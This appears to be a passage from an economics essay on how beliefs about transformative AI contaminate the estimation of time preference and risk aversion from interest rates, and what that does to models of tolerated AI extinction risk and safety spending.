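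Patience can also raise the tolerated risk when AI brings only consumption. With γ = 1 and 10% growth, lowering ρ from 1% to 0.5% raises Jones's δ* from 36% to 42%. When γ is about 1.3, the same change in ρ has almost no effect. The effect changes sign because of the ceiling on wellbeing. With γ = 2, people approach the ceiling with or without AI, so AI's advantage shrinks over time, and a more patient planner gives more weight to the years when it is small. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so the gap in wellbeing between fast and ordinary growth widens every year, and a more patient planner gives more weight to the years when it is large.

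Growiec and Prettner's results contain the same reversal. Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% with rapid growth after AI takes over most important decisions. In one scenario, the takeover carries an immediate chance of extinction. In another, extinction is certain but comes later, and Growiec and Prettner calculate the earliest extinction date the planner would accept. The table gives their results for growth of 30% a year.

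| ρ | Tolerated immediate risk, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | Earliest acceptable extinction, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.7% | 0.278% | 0.00127% | 30 years |
| 3% | 45.4% | 0.280% | 0.00115% | 42 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | 0.217% | 0.00071% | 85 years |
| 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.080% | 0.00020% | 267 years |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. In their results, the tolerated risk does rise with patience when γ = 1, but it falls when γ = 2, and when γ = 1.5 it rises slightly and then falls.

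The last column shows that the sign can also depend on the kind of danger. With γ = 1, a more patient planner accepts a larger chance of immediate extinction but requires certain extinction to come later. Survivors of the immediate gamble get rapid growth forever, which a more patient planner values more. When extinction is certain, growth ends on a fixed date, and a more patient planner gives more weight to the years after that date.

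There is therefore no general rule for correcting a model's result when ρ turns out to reflect beliefs about AI, and the modeller has to rerun the model.

### When curvature also changes the value of life

The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model tolerates only tiny risks when γ is above 1. For γ = 2, ρ = 3% and 30% growth, that planner accepts a risk of about one in 87,000, while Jones's planner accepts a risk of several per cent. Most of the difference comes from how the two models value being alive.

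Jones adjusts the utility function for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead fix the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption when γ = 1, about 430 when γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ = 2. The last two figures are very hard to reconcile with what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

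This makes an error in γ far more serious than one in ρ. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with ρ = 3%, γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the tolerated immediate risk is 0.28%. Suppose a modeller chose these values of ρ and γ to fit an interest rate that was half a percentage point higher because of AI expectations. Correcting ρ to 2.5% leaves the tolerated risk at 0.28%. Correcting γ to about 1.21 instead raises it to roughly 5.9%, about 21 times as much.

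About a factor of ten comes from the value of a year of life, which falls from 430 years of consumption to 42 when γ changes. The interest rate contains no information about that value, so a belief about AI has changed the value of survival in the model. A modeller can prevent this by fixing the value of life separately, as Jones does, and refitting the utility function whenever γ changes.

Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that people's willingness to let consumption vary over time may say little about humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

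### Models that ask a different question

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that society will develop AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% chance of extinction, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. Correcting for half a point of AI belief raises the best amount only slightly, to about 16.4% of GDP if the error was in ρ and 16.3% if it was in γ.

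The answer changes little because Jones takes the value of an average American's remaining life, about $10 million, directly from the figures government agencies use. Discounting affects only the ten-year wait before the danger arrives, and γ affects only how painful it is to give up consumption in the meantime. The calculation also ignores future generations, whose value would depend much more on ρ.

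Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the chance that humanity *ever* destroys itself. In their main model, technology makes the world richer and more dangerous, and a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. With γ above 1, the planner gives up a growing share as people get richer, and the danger eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. That chance is about 65% from today with their parameters. With γ at 1 or below, extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never reduces the danger fast enough, and catastrophe is certain eventually.

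A large error in γ could therefore be decisive for this model. If AI expectations accounted for one percentage point of the 5% interest rate that its parameters imply, the corrected γ would be 1 instead of 1.5, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would drop from 65% to zero. An error in ρ matters less. Lowering ρ from 2% to 1.5% makes the planner value the future more and reduces the yearly risk in the distant future by about a fifth.

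Some policy questions don't depend on these preferences. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that the rate of technological progress that minimises the total risk of catastrophe is usually above zero, because progress also brings safety technology and makes people more willing to pay for safety. Below that rate, faster progress makes people richer and safer, so a planner can recommend it without knowing how much risk a given amount of consumption is worth.

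Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger systems. In one scenario, doing safety research first and then catching up on development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately, without converting one into the other. A regulator who uses these figures still has to decide how much service value to give up for a given reduction in risk, but a mistake in that decision would not change the figures.

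## Can tastes be separated from beliefs about AI?

To correct ρ or γ for beliefs about AI, a modeller has to work out how much of an interest rate comes from tastes and how much from beliefs. Prices alone are not enough to do this, even if the modeller can see the price of every asset.

Suppose that next year consumption either stays the same or doubles because of AI. A claim that pays one unit only if consumption stays the same costs 0.96, and a claim that pays one unit only if consumption doubles costs 0.005. Buying both guarantees one unit, so a safe bond that pays one unit costs 0.965 and the interest rate is 3.6%.

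The price of each claim is the probability that it pays, multiplied by what a unit would be worth today in that case. For the claim on the boom,

0.005 = (probability of the boom) × 2^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

Each row of the table fits both prices exactly.

| γ | ρ | Probability of the boom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 4.0% |

Investors in the bottom row think the boom is four times as likely as those in the top row do, but they value extra consumption much less when they are rich, so they pay the same for the claim. If the modeller knew γ, they could find ρ and the probability from the two prices. Usually the modeller has only the bond price, which fits many more combinations.

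Beliefs about extinction are even harder to separate from tastes, because a claim that pays after everyone is dead is worth nothing, however likely extinction is. A 1% yearly hazard lowers the price of every other claim by about 1% for each year until it pays, and so does an extra percentage point of impatience. Investors with ρ = 2% and no fear of extinction would therefore pay practically the same price for every asset as investors with ρ = 1% who see a 1% yearly chance of it. A modeller who accepts the investors' hazard can simply discount future wellbeing by the total of 2%. But a catastrophe model has to calculate what happens when policy changes the hazard, which requires separate values for the hazard and ρ.

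### Ross's recovery theorem

With an additional assumption, prices can determine both tastes and beliefs, as Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, proved. The method requires the prices of claims in every state the economy might be in, as well as in today's state. Suppose the economy moves between normal times and slumps, and claims that pay one unit next year have these prices:

| Economy today | Claim that pays in normal times | Claim that pays in a slump |
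|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.912 | 0.060 |
| Slump | 0.384 | 0.480 |

Ross assumes that the value today of a unit next year is a constant discount factor, β = 1/(1 + ρ), times the ratio of marginal utility in next year's state to marginal utility in today's state. He calls this transition independence. The four prices then depend on four unknowns: β, the ratio of marginal utility in normal times to marginal utility in a slump (x), and the chance of a slump next year from each starting state. Without the assumption, each price could have its own discount factor, which would make six unknowns.

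Dividing each price by the value of a unit gives a probability, and the probabilities in each row must add up to one:

0.912/β + 0.060x/β = 1

0.384/(βx) + 0.480/β = 1

These equations have two solutions, but in one of them x is −8, which would mean extra consumption does harm in one of the two states. The other is x = 0.8 and β = 0.96. So ρ is 4.2%, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1.25 times as much in a slump, and the chance of a slump next year is 5% in normal times and 50% during a slump. Ross shows that with any finite number of states, exactly one solution makes every marginal utility positive, provided the economy can eventually get from any state to any other.

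### Why AI growth defeats the method

The example works because consumption keeps returning to the same two levels. If AI makes people permanently richer, it won't.

If consumption in the earlier example could double again in any later year with the same probability, the two claims would cost 0.96 and 0.005 every year under the standard utility function, whether or not consumption had just doubled. If a modeller treats "it has just doubled" and "it has not" as the two states, Ross's equations give β = 0.965 and x = 1. The modeller would conclude that ρ is 3.6%, that γ is zero, and that the chance of a boom is 0.5%. If the true values were those in the middle row of the earlier table, the method would greatly overstate people's impatience and put the chance of a boom at a quarter of what they believe it to be. The interest rate in this example is the same in both states, and Ross proves that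 whenever the rate is the same in every state, the method implies that people are indifferent to risk.

Ross himself points out that when consumption grows at a random rate around a trend, prices provide two useful numbers, but the modeller needs three: the trend, γ and the discount rate.

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, explain why Ross's method can count part of people's dislike of risk as a belief that bad outcomes are likely. Multiplying the probability of a state by some number and dividing the stochastic discount factor by the same number leaves the price unchanged, so many combinations of the two fit the same prices. Ross's assumption picks one combination by ruling out any permanent component in the discount factor. That assumption fails whenever shocks to consumption are permanent. It can also fail when people's attitudes to risk differ from their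 attitudes to time, even if consumption always returns to trend.

Steady, predictable growth causes a different problem, because the method then recovers a discount rate of ρ + γg, as Borovička and colleagues show. To extract ρ, a modeller has to know the growth rate that investors expect, including growth from AI.

The method has also done badly in practice. Jackwerth and Menner (2017), in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, applied it to the S&P 500 share index and found that the recovered probabilities were incompatible with later returns, even after adding economically reasonable constraints. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops the assumption that probabilities stay the same over time, but requires prices at more maturities than there are states of the economy, or parameters in the discount factor. That might work for moderate changes in share prices, which many traded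 options cover. It would not reveal the chance of extinction, because claims that pay out on extinction have a price of zero at every maturity.

Modellers therefore need information from outside today's prices.

### Interest rates from before AI

The simplest way to estimate tastes separately is to use an interest rate from before investors thought about transformative AI, together with the growth people expected at the time. A is then zero, so the fitted tastes cannot include beliefs about AI.

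The difficulty is choosing which period's interest rates to use. *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* (Newell, Pizer and Prest, 2021) notes that US government guidance from 2003 used 3% as the real return on government debt, but that real 10-year yields were generally close to zero from 2010 to 2020. *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (Pindyck and Wang, 2009) uses an average rate of 0.8% for 1947 to 2008. The table shows the ρ that fits each rate with γ = 1 and growth of 1.8%.

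| Real interest rate | Fitted ρ |
|---|---|
| 3%, guidance from 2003 | 1.2% |
| 0.8%, average for 1947–2008 | −1.0% |
| About 0%, 10-year yields in 2010–2020 | −1.8% |

The choice of period changes ρ by three percentage points, far more than the half point attributed to AI beliefs in the earlier examples. People can hardly have become that much more patient, so something else must have lowered rates, such as weaker growth prospects or stronger demand for safe assets. A modeller who doesn't know the cause can't tell which period best represents tastes.

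Interest rates from earlier decades also reflect the fears of their time. Pindyck and Wang describe nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as the potential catastrophe that dominated all others from about 1950 until the Soviet Union broke up. There was no historical record for estimating its probability, so nobody can remove its effect from the interest rates of those years with any confidence. It is even uncertain whether the risk raised or lowered rates, since such a war might have left survivors.

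### Subtracting what people say they expect

A modeller who wants to use current rates could ask people what they expect of AI, calculate A from their answers, and subtract it. The result depends heavily on whom the modeller asks.

Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, though the answers varied with the question's wording. Growiec and Prettner list median dates of 2047 from a later survey of AI researchers and 2030 from Metaculus users in February 2025.

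The next table turns three of these dates into yearly probabilities, assuming that AI is equally likely to arrive in every year and that consumption rises tenfold when it does. The last column subtracts the resulting A from the October 2026 10-year yield of 2.78%, with γ = 1 and ordinary growth of 1.8%.

| Whose forecast | Median date | Yearly chance | A, percentage points | Fitted ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
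| Economists | After 2070 | Below 1.5% | Below 1.3 | Above −0.3% |
| AI researchers | 2047 | 3.1% | 2.8 | −1.8% |
| Metaculus users | 2030 | 13% | About 12 | About −11% |

(All three forecasts are more than a year older than the yield, so the table is only a guide.)

A ρ of −11% is absurd. Either bond investors do not share the forecasters' beliefs, or AI would increase consumption by far less than assumed, or the formula leaves out something large. In each case, subtracting the forecasters' beliefs would give a worse estimate of ρ than ignoring AI.

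Estimates of extinction risk vary just as much. According to Growiec and Prettner, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%, with about 8 points from AI. Spread evenly over 75 years, the AI risk adds 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of about 50% would add 0.9 points if it applied to the same period. Growiec and Prettner also report a warning that forecasts like the one on Metaculus may be too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival can't be scored after an extinction.

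The modeller needs to know what bond traders believe, and the Mercatus Center interview with Halperin suggests that they do not share Silicon Valley's expectations. Investment is another possible source of evidence about beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, who infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from technology firms' spending on AI. But the managers who order data centres may have quite different expectations from the pension fund managers who buy Treasury bonds.

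Even with a perfect survey of bond investors, the modeller would still need a model to convert their beliefs into A. Expecting AI raises interest rates in Maresca's 2025 model but lowers them in the later model whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution. A useful survey would therefore also ask investors what they expect to happen to their *own* consumption.

### Estimates that don't use the level of rates

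Some estimates of γ come from how people respond to changes in interest rates. When the rate rises, people have a reason to postpone consumption, so their consumption should grow faster. In the standard model, a rise of one percentage point increases consumption growth by 1/γ points. A constant AI component in the rate doesn't affect this estimate, because the estimate uses only changes in the rate.

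The economist Robert Hall used this approach in 1988. Pindyck and Wang report that he found almost no response in total American consumption, which would make γ very large. A later study of shareholders found that their consumption growth responds more than one for one, which would put γ below 1. Newell and colleagues see little evidence, in Hall's study or later work, that anyone can measure the relationship accurately from market data.

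Changes in beliefs about AI during the sample period could distort this method too. Suppose investors become more confident that AI will make them rich, and the interest rate rises, but the AI doesn't arrive before the sample ends. The researcher sees higher rates without faster consumption growth, concludes that people are less willing to shift consumption over time than they are, and overestimates γ. Data from before 2022 mostly avoid the problem.

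Raj Chetty's 2006 estimate of γ uses hours of work instead of interest rates. Suppose a worker's wage doubles and she has no other income. If she works the same hours, she consumes twice as much, so each extra unit of consumption is worth 2^(−γ) times as much to her as before. Another hour of work also buys twice as many units. With γ = 1 these effects cancel, and she has no reason to change her hours. With γ = 2, an hour's pay is worth only half as much to her as before, so she should work a good deal less. In most studies, higher wages do not reduce hours by nearly that much. Chetty concluded that γ is probably around 1 and that values above 2 are hard to reconcile with how people work. Beliefs about AI are unlikely to affect this estimate much, because the choice is between work and leisure today.

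But a value for γ doesn't determine ρ. A modeller who takes γ from labour supply and then solves for ρ using a current yield will still include all of A in ρ.

Experiments measure impatience directly by offering people a choice between money now and more money later. The discount rates they usually find are far too high for macroeconomic models. Participants may want money now because they are short of cash or doubt that the experimenter will pay them later. Also, someone who can borrow at 5% should wait for any payment that grows faster than 5%, however impatient she is. If participants think like this, the experiment measures the interest rates available to them, which may already reflect beliefs about AI.

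Economists can also recommend values. Moritz Drupp and co-authors (2018) surveyed about 200 experts on discounting, who gave an average ρ of 1.1% and an average γ of 1.35. The experts answered before most investors were thinking about transformative AI, so their answers are probably free of AI beliefs. But the answers are partly ethical judgements. The most common answer for ρ was zero, which many economists defend on moral grounds but few would say describes how people save. The averages, taken together, also describe markets poorly. With growth of 1.8%, they imply an interest rate of 3.5%, but according to Newell and colleagues, the same experts largely agreed that 2% is appropriate.

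### Comparing two assets that pay on the same date

Andrews and Farboodi derive a test that can rule out one explanation for a change in bond prices. It concerns outcomes in which payments become worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has as much as they could want.

Take two bonds that each make a single payment in ten years, one fixed in dollars and the other linked to inflation. Suppose they would cost 0.70 and 0.80 if investors were sure that payments would still be worth something. If investors now see a 10% chance that payments will be worthless by then, both prices fall by a tenth, to 0.63 and 0.72. The ratio of the prices is 0.875 in both cases. In symbols, let M be the stochastic discount factor and let Y and Y′ be what the two assets pay. Then

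price of Y / price of Y′ = E[M·Y | M > 0] / E[M·Y′ | M > 0]

where E[… | M > 0] is the average over the outcomes in which payments still have value. The probability that M is zero multiplies both prices and cancels.

So if the ratio changes around an AI release, investors must have changed their minds about something besides the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, such as inflation or growth in a future where money still matters. In a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty about consumption played little part in the fall in yields around AI releases. That leaves lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. If the ratio also changed, the lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation.

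An unchanged ratio is less informative, because a change in either the chance of an extreme outcome or investors' impatience would multiply both prices by the same factor and leave their ratio the same. The test therefore cannot separate ρ from h or measure the size of either.

It is also exact only when payments lose all their value. After a tenfold rise in consumption with γ = 1, an extra unit of consumption is still worth a tenth of what it otherwise would be. A change in the chance of such a boom can therefore alter the ratio if one asset would pay more in the boom than the other, as the inflation-linked bond would if the boom brought high inflation.

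### Fitting tastes and beliefs together

A more ambitious approach is to choose tastes and beliefs together, so that one model fits several facts about markets. Economists have done this for other catastrophes and for climate policy.

Pindyck and Wang wanted to know how likely investors think it is that a disaster will destroy a large part of the economy's capital. They used American data for 1947 to 2008, a period that contains no such disaster, and worked in stages:

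1. The variance, skewness and kurtosis of monthly share returns (how widely they vary, how lopsided they are and how often extreme returns occur) determine how often shocks arrive and how large they are.
2. Given those risks, the extra return on shares, 6.6% a year, determines risk aversion. The result is γ = 3.1.
3. Given all of this, the safe interest rate of 0.8% determines a relationship between ρ and the willingness to shift consumption over time, which is a separate parameter in their model.

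The calibrated model implies a 1.7% yearly chance of a shock that destroys at least 15% of the capital stock, or 57% over 50 years.

The last stage does not determine ρ. Pindyck and Wang choose a high willingness to shift consumption over time, which gives a ρ of 5.0%. With the standard utility function, in which γ sets both risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption, their equations give 8.0%. The simple Ramsey rule with the same γ, the same interest rate and their growth rate of 2% gives −5.3%. The last two figures differ by more than 13 points, mostly because of everyday volatility. Pindyck and Wang measure this volatility from the stock market, where it is much larger than in consumption. The allowance for sudden shocks accounts for about 2 points. So in a joint calibration, the choice of how to measure ordinary risk can change ρ more than the allowance for catastrophes does.

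Extinction doesn't fit into this framework. In Pindyck and Wang's model, fear of a very large shock makes safe bonds expensive, whereas fear of extinction makes them cheap. If investors also feared extinction, Pindyck and Wang's estimate of γ would still hold, because the extra return on shares over bonds does not depend on a risk that wipes out both equally. But ρ would include the whole extinction hazard.

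For climate policy, Newell and colleagues fit ρ and γ to both the level of interest rates and their decline at longer horizons, using 2,000 simulated paths of economic growth. The table gives their preferred results for four possible near-term rates.

| Near-term rate | Fitted ρ | Fitted γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0% | 0.99 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.25 |
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.53 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 1.86 |

The fitted values of ρ and γ both rise with the interest rate, so they would both be distorted if that rate reflected beliefs about AI. If a modeller used a rate of 3% and one percentage point of it was due to AI, ρ would be 0.7 percentage points too high and γ would be 0.28 too high. In Jones's comparison of two futures, with infinite consumption and an unchanged death rate, correcting both errors would raise the tolerated risk from about 15% to 27%. The estimates also depend on how interest rates are assumed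 to behave in the long run. For a near-term rate of 2%, the six statistical models that Newell and colleagues try give values of γ between 0.51 and 1.34.

Their treatment of climate damage is a good precedent for AI. Climate change will reduce future consumption, but the historical interest rates they use reflect little of that damage, so they fit ρ and γ with growth forecasts that leave it out. They add the damage only when they use the fitted parameters to calculate the cost of carbon emissions. When they include the damage in the growth forecasts as a check, γ falls from 1.53 to 1.40 for a near-term rate of 3%. A modeller of AI can do the same by pairing old interest rates with growth forecasts that leave out AI, and current rates with forecasts that include whatever investors now expect from it.

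Current rates, however, would require quite different growth forecasts. Newell and colleagues limit the most extreme simulated growth rates, which lie outside historical experience or expert opinion. The limit affects less than 1% of the draws at either end and makes sense for climate policy. But growth of 30% a year is also far outside historical experience, and it may account for most of A in a model of transformative AI.

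A joint calibration could also use the timing of AI. If impatience is the same at every horizon and investors expect AI mainly in the 2030s, interest rates for that decade should be higher than for the years before it. ρ could not explain this difference, so it would provide information about h + q. But the modeller would have to remove term premiums first, and would learn only how much the yearly chance changes from one decade to the next. The modeller still could not distinguish a hazard that is the same every year from impatience.

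### Which remedies break the circle?

Interest rates from before investors thought about AI avoid the circularity, as does evidence from outside financial markets if the modeller uses it for both ρ and γ. The other remedies only narrow the range of plausible values. Surveys help if they reach the people who set bond prices and the modeller knows how those people's beliefs affect rates. The price-ratio test can rule out an explanation but can't supply a parameter. Joint calibration enforces consistency and can determine γ under strong assumptions, but it can't separate impatience from a constant perceived risk of extinction. A modeller who fits ρ to today's yields has to assume a value for that perceived risk, and should show how the results change with it.

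Taking tastes from a survey of discounting experts avoids the circularity but does not give a precise answer. In Jones's model, the survey's average values imply that infinite consumption is worth up to a 24% chance of extinction. Its median values, a ρ of 0.5% and a γ of 1, imply that it is worth any chance below 100%.

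## How should calibration change if markets misprice AI?

Suppose a modeller knows exactly what bond investors believe about AI and thinks they are badly wrong. The modeller should still use the investors' beliefs to infer their preferences, but should use the beliefs that the evidence supports to decide whether AI is worth the risk.

A doctor faces a similar problem with a patient who refuses a knee operation because he believes one patient in five dies of it. The real risk is one in a thousand. His refusal shows how he weighs a painful knee against a 20% chance of death, so the doctor needs his mistaken figure to understand his choice and the real figure to advise him.

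### Whose beliefs belong where

A saver makes her plans with the probabilities in her own head. At her best plan,

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) / (1 + ρ) × E_m[u′(c₁)]

where E_m is the average over next year's outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that savers in the market give them. The equation holds whether or not those probabilities are right. With the outcomes considered earlier (ordinary growth, a jump in consumption, extinction), it becomes

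ρ = r − γg₀ − A_m

where A_m is the part of the interest rate that comes from the savers' beliefs about AI.

The effects of a policy depend on what AI will really do. So the modeller should judge a policy by

E_e[ sum over future years of u(c_t) / (1 + ρ)^t ]

where E_e uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, and years after extinction count as zero. Both formulas contain the same ρ, because it describes how people value later wellbeing. The probabilities can differ, and the gap between them is the mispricing.

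Take an interest rate of 5%, ordinary growth of 2% and γ = 2. A modeller who leaves AI out gets a ρ of 1%. The table compares three modellers.

| AI component in the rate | What the modeller subtracts | Fitted ρ | True ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because investors ignore AI | Nothing | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| None, because investors ignore AI | 3 points, the modeller's own estimate | −2% | 1% |

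The modeller in the bottom row thinks AI *should* add three points to the interest rate, and so subtracts three points that investors never added. In Jones's comparison of two futures, with a death rate of 1%, the weight on a future year falls by ρ + 1% a year, so with ρ = −2% it rises by 1% a year. Total wellbeing is then infinite with or without AI, and the tolerated risk is undefined.

Smaller versions of this mistake are harder to notice because the model still produces a result. If AI brings infinite consumption and leaves the death rate unchanged, a modeller who wrongly subtracts 1.5 points gets a tolerated risk of 2.9% instead of 7.1%, and one who subtracts 1.9 points gets 0.7%. The more these modellers think AI should affect interest rates, the lower the tolerated risk they calculate, purely because of the fitting error.

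The mistake can also be hard to notice when the modeller's belief is about extinction. Suppose the modeller believes extinction has a 3% chance of happening each year, subtracts three points when fitting, and then puts the 3% back into the model as a hazard. The weight on future years falls by −2% + 1% + 3% = 2% a year, which looks unremarkable, but the correct figure is 5%. The error becomes noticeable when the modeller evaluates a policy that halves the hazard. If every year of survival is equally valuable, the policy quadruples the value of the future in the mistaken model but raises it by only 43% in the correct one. Removing the hazard altogether would seem infinitely valuable, when it should multiply the value of the future by 2.5.

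### Why market neglect makes calibration safer

If investors ignore AI, a naive ρ reflects no beliefs about it. A modeller who thinks investors have missed something important can therefore use the naive ρ and still add as much AI growth and extinction risk as the evidence supports.

People who think AI is overhyped may need to make a larger correction. If investors have priced in half a percentage point of AI growth that will never happen, the naive ρ is half a point too high.

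Disagreement with investors also changes the test for double counting, because the complete model should no longer reproduce the market rate. If investors' expectations about AI add 0.5 percentage points to the interest rate, but the modeller thinks AI should add 3, the fitted ρ is 0.5% and the complete model gives a rate of 0.5% + 4% + 3% = 7.5%. This exceeds the observed 5% by the 2.5 points of mispricing. For the test, the modeller should use the investors' probabilities, which should reproduce the observed 5%.

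### Do markets misprice AI?

The argument for trusting prices is that anyone who knows better than the market can make money by trading until the price is right. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a podcast from September 2025, Halperin adds that prices reflect the views of the marginal trader, who is indifferent between buying and selling, and that these views can differ from the average opinion. He also says that people who have studied a question closely tend to bet more on it.

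Halperin's most vivid example is Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Alchian looked at which metal producers' shares had risen around the first hydrogen bomb tests and concluded that the bomb's secret ingredient was lithium. His superiors made him burn the report. Halperin warns against reading much into single stories, and this one is about a fact that some people already knew, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

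Halperin's 2026 statements are about how much AI the bond market expects. In the March Mercatus Center interview, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Halperin's view from September that real rates would be near 10% if investors believed the AI executives who talk about growth of that size.

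In the podcast, Halperin called himself substantially more bullish on transformative AI than markets are, and said he had moved at least half of his working time to the economics of AI. If he were building a catastrophe model, he would need to use the market's beliefs to estimate preferences from interest rates, and his own beliefs to judge policy.

Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* that Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested in August that long-term yields may be rising because investors expect AI to raise productivity. This is compatible with Halperin's view because the two are discussing different amounts of growth. When γ = 2, an extra quarter of a percentage point of growth adds half a point to the interest rate, which is enough to produce the middle row of the table. That much extra growth is far below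 explosive growth of 30%, and Halperin told the Mercatus Center that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. A modeller may therefore have to correct for AI optimism even if investors dismiss transformative AI.

Attention to AI doesn't guarantee accurate prices, as an episode from February 2026 may show. The research firm Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which AI replaces office workers and consumer spending collapses. The memo spread widely and the stock market fell, though it is uncertain whether the memo was the cause. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the episode showed how far ahead markets look. He was also unconvinced by the memo's economics, because the income from whatever firms produce has to go to someone. If the memo did move the market, investors were thinking hard about AI but reacting to a weak argument.

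### Why a mispricing could last

The main objection to the efficient-market argument is that a bet on transformative AI pays off when money no longer matters. The forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* illustrates this with an imaginary machine that pays out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The machine is worthless to whoever owns it on the last day. Nobody would buy it the day before, or the day before that, so its price is zero from the start even if everyone is certain that it will pay.

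A bet on interest rates could pay off sooner if other investors change their minds before AI arrives. An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose 56% of its value if its yield jumped from 3.05%, the July 2026 level, to the 5.9% that Chow and his co-authors calculated for a market in which investors expect AI. Someone who had sold such bonds short would make a large profit and have time to spend it. But the post argues that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved much.

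Betting against a mispriced market ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere until other investors change their minds. Halperin gives the example of presidential election betting, where hopeless candidates can trade at absurdly high prices four years ahead. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if such a candidate wins costs 4 cents. Betting against the candidate costs 96 cents and returns $1 four years later, or about 1% a year. A government bond pays more, so investors have little reason to correct the price. Halperin therefore trusts markets more about the next few years than about the distant future. He takes current rates as evidence against AI arriving by 2027, but as weaker evidence about later decades.

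Limits on borrowing also weaken the bet. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years would like to borrow against that wealth now, but banks don't accept expected wealth as security. A commenter on the forum post, who knew many investors expecting transformative AI soon, said these investors bought AI shares and were drawn to cheap 30-year mortgages. They were planning for futures in which property still matters. These bets can move the prices of AI companies, but they reveal much less about how likely investors think extinction is.

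It may also be that few investors have studied the question. One reply to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* points out that no analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Halperin thinks ideas about AI are spreading through the financial industry, but he also said in 2025 that banks' average forecasts of growth over ten years had hardly changed. His example of an investor who takes AI seriously was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects interest rates to rise and runs a fund of about $1.5 billion, which is about 1/20,000 the size of the US government's debt.

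Part of this dispute is about the word "efficient", which can mean either that nobody can easily make money from a market's mistakes or that its prices are right. For most shares, the first kind of efficiency leads to the second, because traders who spot a mistake profit by correcting it, but this doesn't hold for extinction. A commenter on the forum post by tmychow and colleagues said that if traders aren't analysing transformative AI, it may be because they see no way to profit from the answer.

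Investors have more reason to study AI growth than AI extinction, because they would survive a moderate boom and still value extra money. If markets misprice AI, investors probably neglect extinction more than growth. A modeller who agrees would subtract something for growth, but little or nothing for extinction, when fitting ρ to interest rates. The modeller could still include a substantial extinction risk when evaluating policy.

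Many of these objections weaken the case for using interest rates to forecast AI but leave rates usable for calibration. The post with the imaginary machine criticizes rates by comparing them to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers. Such a poll would be of little use for predicting when AI will arrive, but it would supply the beliefs savers acted on, which are needed to estimate how patient they are.

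### False beliefs and frictions

Savers with false beliefs still choose what seems best to them, so a modeller who knows their beliefs can infer their preferences. Better information would correct those beliefs, but it would not remove frictions. If something stops people from saving or borrowing as much as they want, or if they hold bonds for reasons other than the return, the Ramsey rule may not hold even when everyone's beliefs are correct.

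Consider a worker with ρ = 1% and γ = 2 who is certain that AI will raise her income by 5% a year. She would gladly borrow at any interest rate below 11%. The rate is 5%, but no bank will lend to her, so she spends exactly what she earns. A modeller who applied the rule to her would calculate that ρ = 5% − 2 × 5% = −5% and would think her extraordinarily patient. For someone who cannot borrow, the rule is only an inequality,

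r ≤ ρ + γg

so the calculation gives the lowest value that ρ could have. The modeller should apply the rule to people who hold bonds and could hold more or fewer of them, using *their* expected consumption growth.

Bond prices can also reflect regulation, since banks and insurers have to hold some safe assets, as well as the convenience yield on government debt. If k is the yield that investors give up for these reasons, then

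r = ρ + γg₀ + A_m − k

With k = 0.5 points and no AI beliefs, a 5% yield implies a ρ of 1.5%, so the naive 1% is too low. If A_m is also 0.5 points, the two errors cancel, and correcting only one would make the estimate worse.

The rule can hold even when a market is missing. In Chen's model, households buy listed AI shares because they cannot buy private ones, and this distorts share prices even though nobody is wrong about AI. But if households can still trade safe bonds, the rule holds for each household's own consumption once the model allows for the risk of losing out.

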